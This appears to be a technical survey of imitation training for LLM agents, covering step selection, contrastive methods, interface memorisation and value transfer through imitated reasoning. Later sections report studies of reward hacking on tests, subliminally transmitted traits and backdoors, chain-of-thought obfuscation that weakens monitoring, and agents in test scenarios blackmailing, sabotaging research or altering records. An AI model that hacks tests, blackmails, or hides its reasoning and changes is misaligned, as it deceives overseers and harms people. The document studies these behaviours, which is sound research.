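In the training environments, agents trained on the critical steps scored 6 points higher than agents trained on randomly selected steps. In unfamiliar environments, the difference was only 0.3 points, so there is little evidence that choosing critical steps improves generalisation. Compared with agents trained on all steps, those trained on random steps scored nearly as high in the training environments and slightly higher in unfamiliar ones, which suggests that many steps were redundant.

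The last row gives a reason not to select steps by loss. Chen and colleagues argue that a step can be hard to predict because it matters or because the teacher does it in an unusual way, and that training on such steps teaches too many of the teacher's quirks.

### Comparing the teacher's action with alternatives

A demonstration doesn't show which plausible but wrong actions to avoid. In *Agent Learning via Early Experience*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) let the student propose other actions at each point in the teacher's trajectories, carry them out and observe the results. The method needs no rewards and uses these results in two ways.

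In implicit world modelling, the student learns to predict the result of each action before training on the demonstrations. ActObs uses only the results of the teacher's actions. In self-reflection, the initial version of the student sees the results of the teacher's action and an alternative, and explains why the teacher's was better. The student then learns to write this explanation followed by the teacher's action. The table gives success rates for Llama-3.1-8B.

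| Benchmark | Imitation | World modelling | Self-reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, familiar tasks | 80.5% | 85.9% | 85.2% |
| ALFWorld, unfamiliar tasks | 63.3% | 78.1% | 72.7% |
| ScienceWorld | 54.7% | 57.0% | 68.0% |
| TravelPlanner (itineraries with constraints) | 17.2% | 25.0% | 32.2% |
| WebShop | 47.3% | 58.6% | 58.2% |
| WebArena-Lite | 4.9% | 8.5% | 8.5% |

Training the model on rationales it wrote for the teacher's actions, without trying any alternatives and seeing their results, lowered the score to 25.0% on WebShop and 74.2% on ALFWorld. On WebShop, both methods beat imitation on the full set of demonstrations with only one eighth of them.

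Self-reflection can produce explanations that rely on hindsight. Explaining that a shirt exceeds the budget is sound if the page shows its price, but explaining that a file contains nothing useful is not, because the agent could know this only after opening it. Neither self-reflection nor world modelling demonstrates how to recover from a mistake. World modelling shows the student where its wrong actions lead, but the student learns which actions to take only from points in the teacher's histories. DAgger would also supply the right action after the mistake.

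Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Critical Training*, object that self-reflection still teaches the student to copy a fixed explanation. Their method, ACT, shows the student the teacher's action and one alternative in random order, and asks it to reason and choose. Reinforcement learning rewards the student for choosing the teacher's action, regardless of its reasoning. The student is then trained by ordinary imitation, and the finished agent is never shown pairs of actions. The results for Qwen3-8B follow.

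| Training | ALFWorld, familiar | ALFWorld, unfamiliar | WebShop | ScienceWorld (score) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 85.7% | 79.9% | 28.0% | 21.9 |
| Imitation for twice as long | 84.8% | 79.1% | 31.4% | 22.0 |
| Self-reflection | 86.4% | 79.1% | 30.9% | 22.8 |
| ACT, then imitation | 89.8% | 83.6% | 32.0% | 32.9 |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 94.3% | 90.8% | 39.5% | 30.5 |
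| ACT, imitation, then reinforcement learning | 96.2% | 91.5% | 42.8% | 34.6 |

ACT's advantage is clearest on ScienceWorld. On WebShop, longer imitation did almost as well, and most differences shrank after reinforcement learning. Replacing ACT's first stage with DPO on the same pairs gave 33.6 on ScienceWorld and 41.4% on WebShop, so comparing actions by any method seems to provide much of the benefit there.

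The comparison may also understate how well self-reflection works, because it used one alternative per step, while Zhang and colleagues found that two to four worked best. Liu and colleagues included only the self-reflection variant, so they did not test ACT against world modelling, the other competing method.

ACT also made the model less likely to follow a wrong rationale. Liu and colleagues inserted a plausible but wrong rationale before the model chose between two ALFWorld actions. The original model chose correctly in 2% of cases and the ACT model in 51%. The ACT model's accuracy was 86.5% with its own reasoning and 80.8% with no rationale, so its reasoning helped a little.

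Chen and Yuille (2026), in *Agentic-DPO*, obtain the contrast without running the environment. At each step of a demonstration, the current student proposes four actions. The method discards those equivalent to the teacher's action $a^+$ and takes the most probable of the rest as the rejected action $a^-$. With $s$ for the history, $\sigma$ for the logistic function, $\beta$ for a scale factor and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ for the student after initial SFT, the loss is

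$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a^+ \mid s)}{\pi_\theta(a^- \mid s)} - \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a^+ \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a^- \mid s)}\right]\right).$$

The loss depends only on the ratio of the two probabilities, so it can fall while the teacher's action becomes less likely, as long as the probability of the rejected action falls by a larger factor. Chen and Yuille therefore add an SFT term. Without it, a 2-billion-parameter student's accuracy on the tool-use benchmark StableToolBench fell from 90.9% to 72.5%. Zhang and colleagues had also tried DPO, and their training collapsed within tens of steps.

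Agentic-DPO also presents the same decision in several formats and under different tool names. On StableToolBench, these variations account for most of the 2-billion-parameter student's gain. It scored 57.1% with SFT alone, 83.4% with SFT and the variations, and 90.9% with the full method, which adds the contrast. The contrast mattered more on the retail tasks of τ-bench, where the agent serves a simulated customer. There, a 9-billion-parameter student scored 21.7% with SFT alone, 23.8% with the variations and 41.4% with the full method. GRPO reached 40.0%, but each of its training steps took 13.6 times as long as an SFT step, compared with 1.6 times for Agentic-DPO.

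Both ACT and Agentic-DPO assume that the teacher's action is better than the alternative. In the `stats.py` task, searching for `mean` would be as reasonable a first step as opening the file, but either method could train the student against it. Chen and Yuille note that their method cannot cover situations that arise only from the student's own earlier mistakes. To partly make up for this, they insert an error and its correction into some of their training histories.

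### Learning the task or its interface

A student can do well on a benchmark partly because it has memorised the action names. Gu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT*, test for this by renaming the actions in 16 environments. One version replaces the names with synonyms, such as `press` for `click`, and the other replaces them with meaningless symbols. The tasks and the effects of the actions stay the same, and the prompt still describes what each action does.

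The largest drop was in AgentLM, the Llama 2 models that Zeng and colleagues trained for *AgentTuning*. The middle-sized model scored 61.2 on WebShop with the original names, 4.4 with synonyms and 3.1 with symbols. GPT-3.5 improved slightly under both changes. Renaming can also make a task harder for a model without this training. GPT-5-mini fell from 36.2 to 1.3 with symbols, but large drops were much less common among such models.

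Newer student models retained more of what they had learned. Gu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on trajectories from the AgentGym environments and tested it before and after.

| Environment | Training | Original names | Synonyms | Symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | Before | 10.8 | 13.3 | 14.6 |
| | After | 86.4 | 80.4 | 84.7 |
| ScienceWorld | Before | 60.1 | 55.3 | 50.8 |
| | After | 86.2 | 67.1 | 59.5 |
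| ALFWorld | Before | 46.0 | 47.0 | 52.0 |
| | After | 51.0 | 36.5 | 37.5 |

On WebShop, the student kept nearly all of its gain when the interface changed, so it had learned how to shop. On ScienceWorld, a gain of 26 points shrank to 12 with synonyms and 9 with symbols. On ALFWorld, a gain of 5 points became a loss of more than 10. Testing only on the original interface would have shown an improvement in all three cases.

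The failures also show the agent not recovering from its mistakes. In one WebShop run, it kept writing `click[...]` although the environment repeatedly returned a message that only `find[...]` and `press[...]` were valid. The teacher had presumably never needed to respond to such a message.

Gu and colleagues also offered agents both names for the same action and measured which they preferred. If the agent uses the original name $u_k$ times and the synonym $v_k$ times in task $k$, its interface reliance over $K$ tasks is the geometric mean

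$$\mathrm{IR} = \left(\prod_{k=1}^{K} \frac{u_k + 1}{v_k + 1}\right)^{1/K}.$$

A preference score of 1 means that the agent favors neither the familiar name nor the new one when both work. The middle-sized AgentLM scored 15.5 on ALFWorld but 1.0 on WebShop, where renaming had hurt it most. An agent may therefore show no preference and still fail when the familiar name is missing, so this measure cannot replace the renaming test.

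Familiarity with tool names helps an agent that will always use the same tools, but it gives little reason to expect the agent to work with others. *TimeWarp* found similar brittleness in web agents trained on a single version of a site. Chen and colleagues also used the training interface when they scored critical steps on their training environments, so their scores do not show how much of the gain would remain if the tools were renamed.

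Varying the interface during training helps the student model handle altered interfaces. When Chen and Yuille removed the variations from Agentic-DPO, the gap between the 2-billion-parameter student's scores on the normal and altered versions of StableToolBench grew from 5.4 to 11.4 points. With the variations, the student scored 89.6% on the two kinds of alteration related to its training and 86.9% on seven others.

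More training on a fixed interface has less predictable effects. Gu and colleagues followed Qwen3-8B through eight passes over the *AgentTuning* trajectories. On database tasks, the score with the original names rose early, while the scores with new names fell and recovered only later. A developer who chose a checkpoint by the original score alone could pick one from when the model depended most on the original names.

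## Values and habits passed on through imitated reasoning

A student can memorise action names even though its developer did not mean to teach them. It can also learn unintended lessons from the teacher's thoughts, because they record which options the teacher considered and why it rejected some. Developers also use this effect deliberately, by training models on thoughts that give reasons for good conduct. Most of the experiments use single answers or chat, and only one study measures the effect on agents with tools.

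### Honest answers after suspicious thoughts

Suppose the teacher in the `stats.py` run had written that it could delete the failing test, then decided to repair `mean` instead. The run would pass every check on its outcome, so a success filter would keep it. With the full loss, the student would learn to write both the repair and the thought about deleting the test.

*Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* (Azarbal et al., 2025) shows that data of this kind can make a model cheat more. The researchers gave GPT-4o-mini coding problems with visible test cases, one of which was wrong. The model could pass every test only by special-casing the wrong one, which they counted as a hack. When they instructed the model in a system prompt to pass the tests even if it had to special-case them, 28% of its answers were hacks. They sampled ten answers per problem, selected honest ones, and removed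 any remaining hacks with a language-model judge and by hand, which left 146 examples.

They fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on these examples in two ways and tested it on new problems of the same kind. When the training text included the original system prompt, the model hacked less than before. When they replaced that prompt with a more innocent one, the model hacked more than before, even though every answer in the data was honest. It hacked nearly as often as a model trained only on hacks with the original prompt in place. A commenter on the post objected to that last comparison because keeping the prompt may teach a model to hack only when told to.

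Azarbal and colleagues attribute the increase to the thoughts. Half of them mention the test cases, 32% state an intention to pass the tests, and 20% point out that a test is wrong. In one example, the model considers adding a condition to satisfy a wrong test, then writes a correct function. Without the prompt that encouraged hacking, there is no reason in the context for this focus on the tests, so the student learns it as a general habit.

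Invented rates illustrate how honest examples could have this effect. Suppose a model thinks about special-casing in 5% of its answers and does it in half of those, so it hacks 2.5% of the time. After training, it might think about special-casing in 32% of its answers but do it in only a fifth of those, so it would hack 6.4% of the time. A model that already thought about special-casing in 80% of its answers would have little room to do so more often. If that rate stayed at 80%, its hacking would fall from 40% to 16%.

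The results for other OpenAI models fit this pattern. Training on the same data increased hacking in GPT-4o but reduced it in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had hacked often before training. In every model, replacing the prompt led to more hacking than keeping it.

The evidence that the habit is passed on through the thoughts is still indirect, because no experiment trained a model on the answers alone. Azarbal agreed in the comments that this would be a valuable test. Training with the masked-thought loss would be another. In the invented example, a model trained this way would still think about special-casing in about 5% of its answers, and its hacking would fall to 1%. If hacking rose anyway, imitation of the thoughts could not be the main cause.

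The experiment covers one coding task and a multiple-choice version of it, both with single answers. Azarbal and colleagues are almost certain that this mechanism does not explain why frontier models cheat today. In later work, Azarbal and others swapped the prompts in the opposite direction. During reinforcement learning, they generated responses under a prompt that discourages misbehaviour and trained the model to give those responses under a prompt that tolerates it.

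### Traits that a text filter cannot find

A reader can spot suspicious thoughts and remove them, but in 2025 Cloud and colleagues described subliminal learning, in which a student picks up a teacher's trait from data that shows no visible sign of it. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) summarises the procedure. For example, a system prompt makes the teacher express a love of cats, and the teacher then continues lists of numbers. A student trained on these lists becomes more likely to express a love of cats.

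*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) follows this procedure with Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-4B. A filter removes any visible reference to the trait, and the student trains on 10,000 of the remaining examples. The paper then measures how often the student expresses the trait in its answers to fifty questions, such as one about its favourite animal.

The effect is most consistent when teacher and student derive from the same model. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) describes a proposed mechanism that helps explain why. The teacher's system prompt acts much like a fixed vector added to the model's internal activations, and fine-tuning on the teacher's output teaches the student a similar vector. In a network with different internal representations, the same vector would probably represent something else.

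Given this condition, subliminal learning is unlikely to fully explain the hacking result, because the data from GPT-4o-mini also affected other models. Subliminal learning may have added to the effect in GPT-4o-mini, where the increase was largest.

The training method may also matter. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect to LoRA fine-tuning, which trains a small number of added weights. If that is right, developers who update all of a model's weights have less reason to worry. Cloud and colleagues found the effect most reliably through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, whose procedure is not public, so their main results cannot show whether LoRA is responsible.

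It is also uncertain whether the student acquires a value. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* points out that a student whose teacher loves owls may have picked up only the concept of owls, which then comes up more often in its answers. But the paper also cites experiments in which backdoors passed from teacher to student. A backdoor is a behaviour that appears only after a trigger, so ordinary tests can easily miss it.

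Testing the student only for the teacher's known faults may miss other faults it picked up in training. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) measures how much training on output from a teacher with one trait raises the probability of every other trait in the student. The probability of a related trait sometimes rose more than that of the teacher's own trait.

For agent training, the riskiest data comes from a modified copy of the student, such as one that worked under instructions the developer later deleted. This complicates the advice to train a reasoning model on its own thoughts to avoid a foreign style, because a copy with a special prompt or extra fine-tuning might pass on a new trait that an unmodified copy wouldn't have. Masking the thoughts might not prevent this, since lists of numbers can carry a trait without any reasoning, and commands might too.

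Models could also learn to hide their reasons from the thoughts they are trained on. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* warns that rewarding good-looking thoughts in training can make them misleading. If a developer then uses these thoughts to start off the reasoning of later models, those models could partly inherit the obfuscation. The paper does not include an experiment that measures this risk.

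### Thoughts about a written policy

OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes how the company used a deleted prompt to teach its o-series reasoning models a safety policy. OpenAI starts with a reasoning model trained only to be helpful. For each request $x$, the system prompt contains the text $s$ of the policy for that kind of request, and the model writes a thought $z$ and an answer $a$ that apply it. A second model, which also has the policy, filters the results. OpenAI then deletes the policy from the prompt and fine-tunes the model on what remains:

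$$(z, a) \sim p(z, a \mid s, x), \qquad \text{loss} = -\log \pi_\theta(z \mid x) - \log \pi_\theta(a \mid x, z).$$

To lower this loss, the student must use the policy in its thoughts without being able to read it. It can learn to do this because the same policy applies to many requests, as do the expert instructions that MiniMax deletes. Reinforcement learning then trains the student further, with rewards from a model that can read the policy.

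The loss on the thoughts is essential to this method. With the masked-thought loss, the teacher's thought would already quote the relevant rules, and the student would get no direct training in recalling them. Azarbal and colleagues' experiment has the same structure, but with encouragement to hack in place of the policy, so the method can pass on bad preoccupations as well as good ones.

In OpenAI's comparison of o1 with GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, o1 was better at resisting attempts to trick it into harmful answers and refused fewer harmless requests. The models differ in much more than their safety training, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the method. In the accompanying paper, Guan and colleagues report ablations showing that supervising the thoughts gives the model a strong starting point and that reinforcement learning refines its safety reasoning.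 The benchmarks consist of chat requests, so they test whether a model refuses to give harmful help but not how it acts with tools.

Later studies applied the method to open models, also in chat. For *STAR-1* (2025), GPT-4o sorted harmful requests into eight categories, and DeepSeek-R1 received each request with a policy based on the usage rules of OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic. From 41,000 such combinations, the researchers selected 1,000 examples. Training on these raised the safety scores of open reasoning models by an average of 40% and lowered their reasoning scores by 1.1%. The small loss suggests that brief training on another model's safety reasoning need not do much damage to a student model's own reasoning.

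*Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) studied seven teachers and six students, and traced unsafe behaviour in the trained students back to their base models. Learning to reason about safety had evidently not replaced all of the students' earlier behaviour. In *Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes*, Jin, Wu and colleagues question whether long lists of rules suit open models, which often reason less well than OpenAI's, and propose adding example cases.

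Training on thoughts seems to change more than the wording of a refusal. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, compared ordinary SFT with SFT that included reasoning on three models of 8 to 9 billion parameters. They found that how a model computed a refusal internally depended on the training method as well as the safety data. This difference in computation does not necessarily make a model safer.

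### Good conduct with and without reasons

The most direct evidence about agents comes from *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), which tested Anthropic's Claude models in fictional scenarios where an agent has a strong goal and can pursue it by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 took the harmful option in 22% of runs.

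The researchers first trained the model on similar scenarios in which the agent declined the harmful option. For a second dataset, they added instructions to the system prompt while Claude wrote its responses, then deleted the instructions before training. The best instructions were to be open, respect rules and defer to human decisions. The agent declined in every response in both datasets, but the responses in the second more often discussed the ethics of the choice.

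In a third dataset, which has no agents, a user facing an ethical dilemma asks Claude for advice. Claude drafts an answer, then rewrites it to fit Anthropic's constitution, the document that describes how Claude should behave.

| Training data for Claude Sonnet 4 | Size (tokens) | Harmful option taken |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Agent declines | 30 million | 15% |
| Agent declines, written under ethical instructions | 29 million | About 3% |
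| Same method, more data | 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users facing dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

Training on good conduct alone reduced harmful actions by about a third, while training on data with fuller reasons reduced them by more than four fifths. Repeating some of the comparisons with 8,000 transcripts per dataset gave similar results, so the number of examples does not explain the gap.

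Kutasov and colleagues conclude that the reasons matter more than the actions. But the deleted instructions may also have changed other things, such as what the agent did after declining. Claude also wrote the training data for a Claude model, so the instructions could have influenced the student in ways a reader would not notice. The advice data has the same problem. The rate was 19% without the final rewriting step, but rewriting can improve the advice itself as well as the argument for it. Training on the same responses with the reasons removed or masked would separate these effects.

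These reasons were also in the visible response, because extended thinking was off in all of these datasets. The result supports training on visible reasons, but reasons in a separate thinking block might not have the same effect.

Another of their experiments reverses the prompts, as Azarbal's later work does. During training, they placed an instruction to stop at nothing in front of well-behaved responses. This reduced harmful actions further, presumably because the student learned to behave well even when its prompt encouraged misconduct.

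### Principles or a script

Supporters of training on reasons argue that one principle applies to many situations, whereas a demonstration shows the right action in only one. Their best evidence is that training on the advice data, which consist of chat about other people's dilemmas, changed what an agent with tools did. The model trained on these data also did best on a broader automated assessment of misbehaviour. By contrast, Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose training included scenarios similar to the test, almost never blackmailed anyone but misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5.

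Sceptics reply that a student may learn to recite principles that it does not act on. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Deliberative Alignment*, argues that reasoning about written rules helps a model that already has good aims avoid mistakes, but helps a model with bad aims pursue those aims. Kutasov and colleagues report a sign of such recitation in their own models. After training on documents about the constitution, a model answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what it thinks itself. The difference persisted in Claude Opus 4.5.

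However, a script alone would not explain why harmful actions fell from 22% to about 1%. The drop also does not prove that the model now decides by reasoning from principles. Training may instead have changed the character that the model plays. Kutasov and colleagues found more misconduct when the AI in a scenario had a name other than Claude. They also trained models on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs, which reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%. These texts did not demonstrate the test tasks, and many of the stories described ordinary conversations.

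The test that Liu and colleagues used on household agents could show whether the trained agent's conduct depends on its written reasoning. If inserting a bad argument into that reasoning led the agent to blackmail someone, its conduct would depend on the argument. If the agent still refused, training would have changed something that the written reasons do not control. That might be safer, but it would make the written reasons less useful to a monitor.

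The small size of the advice dataset also suggests that developers do not have to use the same loss on all their training data. They could mask the thoughts in coding trajectories to protect the student model's reasoning and still compute the full loss on a separate set of examples about conduct. None of these studies tried this combination.

Later training can also add to or undo what the student learned. Kutasov and colleagues found that the benefit of the constitution documents lasted through reinforcement learning on tasks that rewarded harmless behaviour, but they do not expect it to stop a model from learning to cheat in tasks that reward cheating. In simulated deployments that Anthropic published after these improvements, agents still altered records, hid a code change and mislabelled a transcript.
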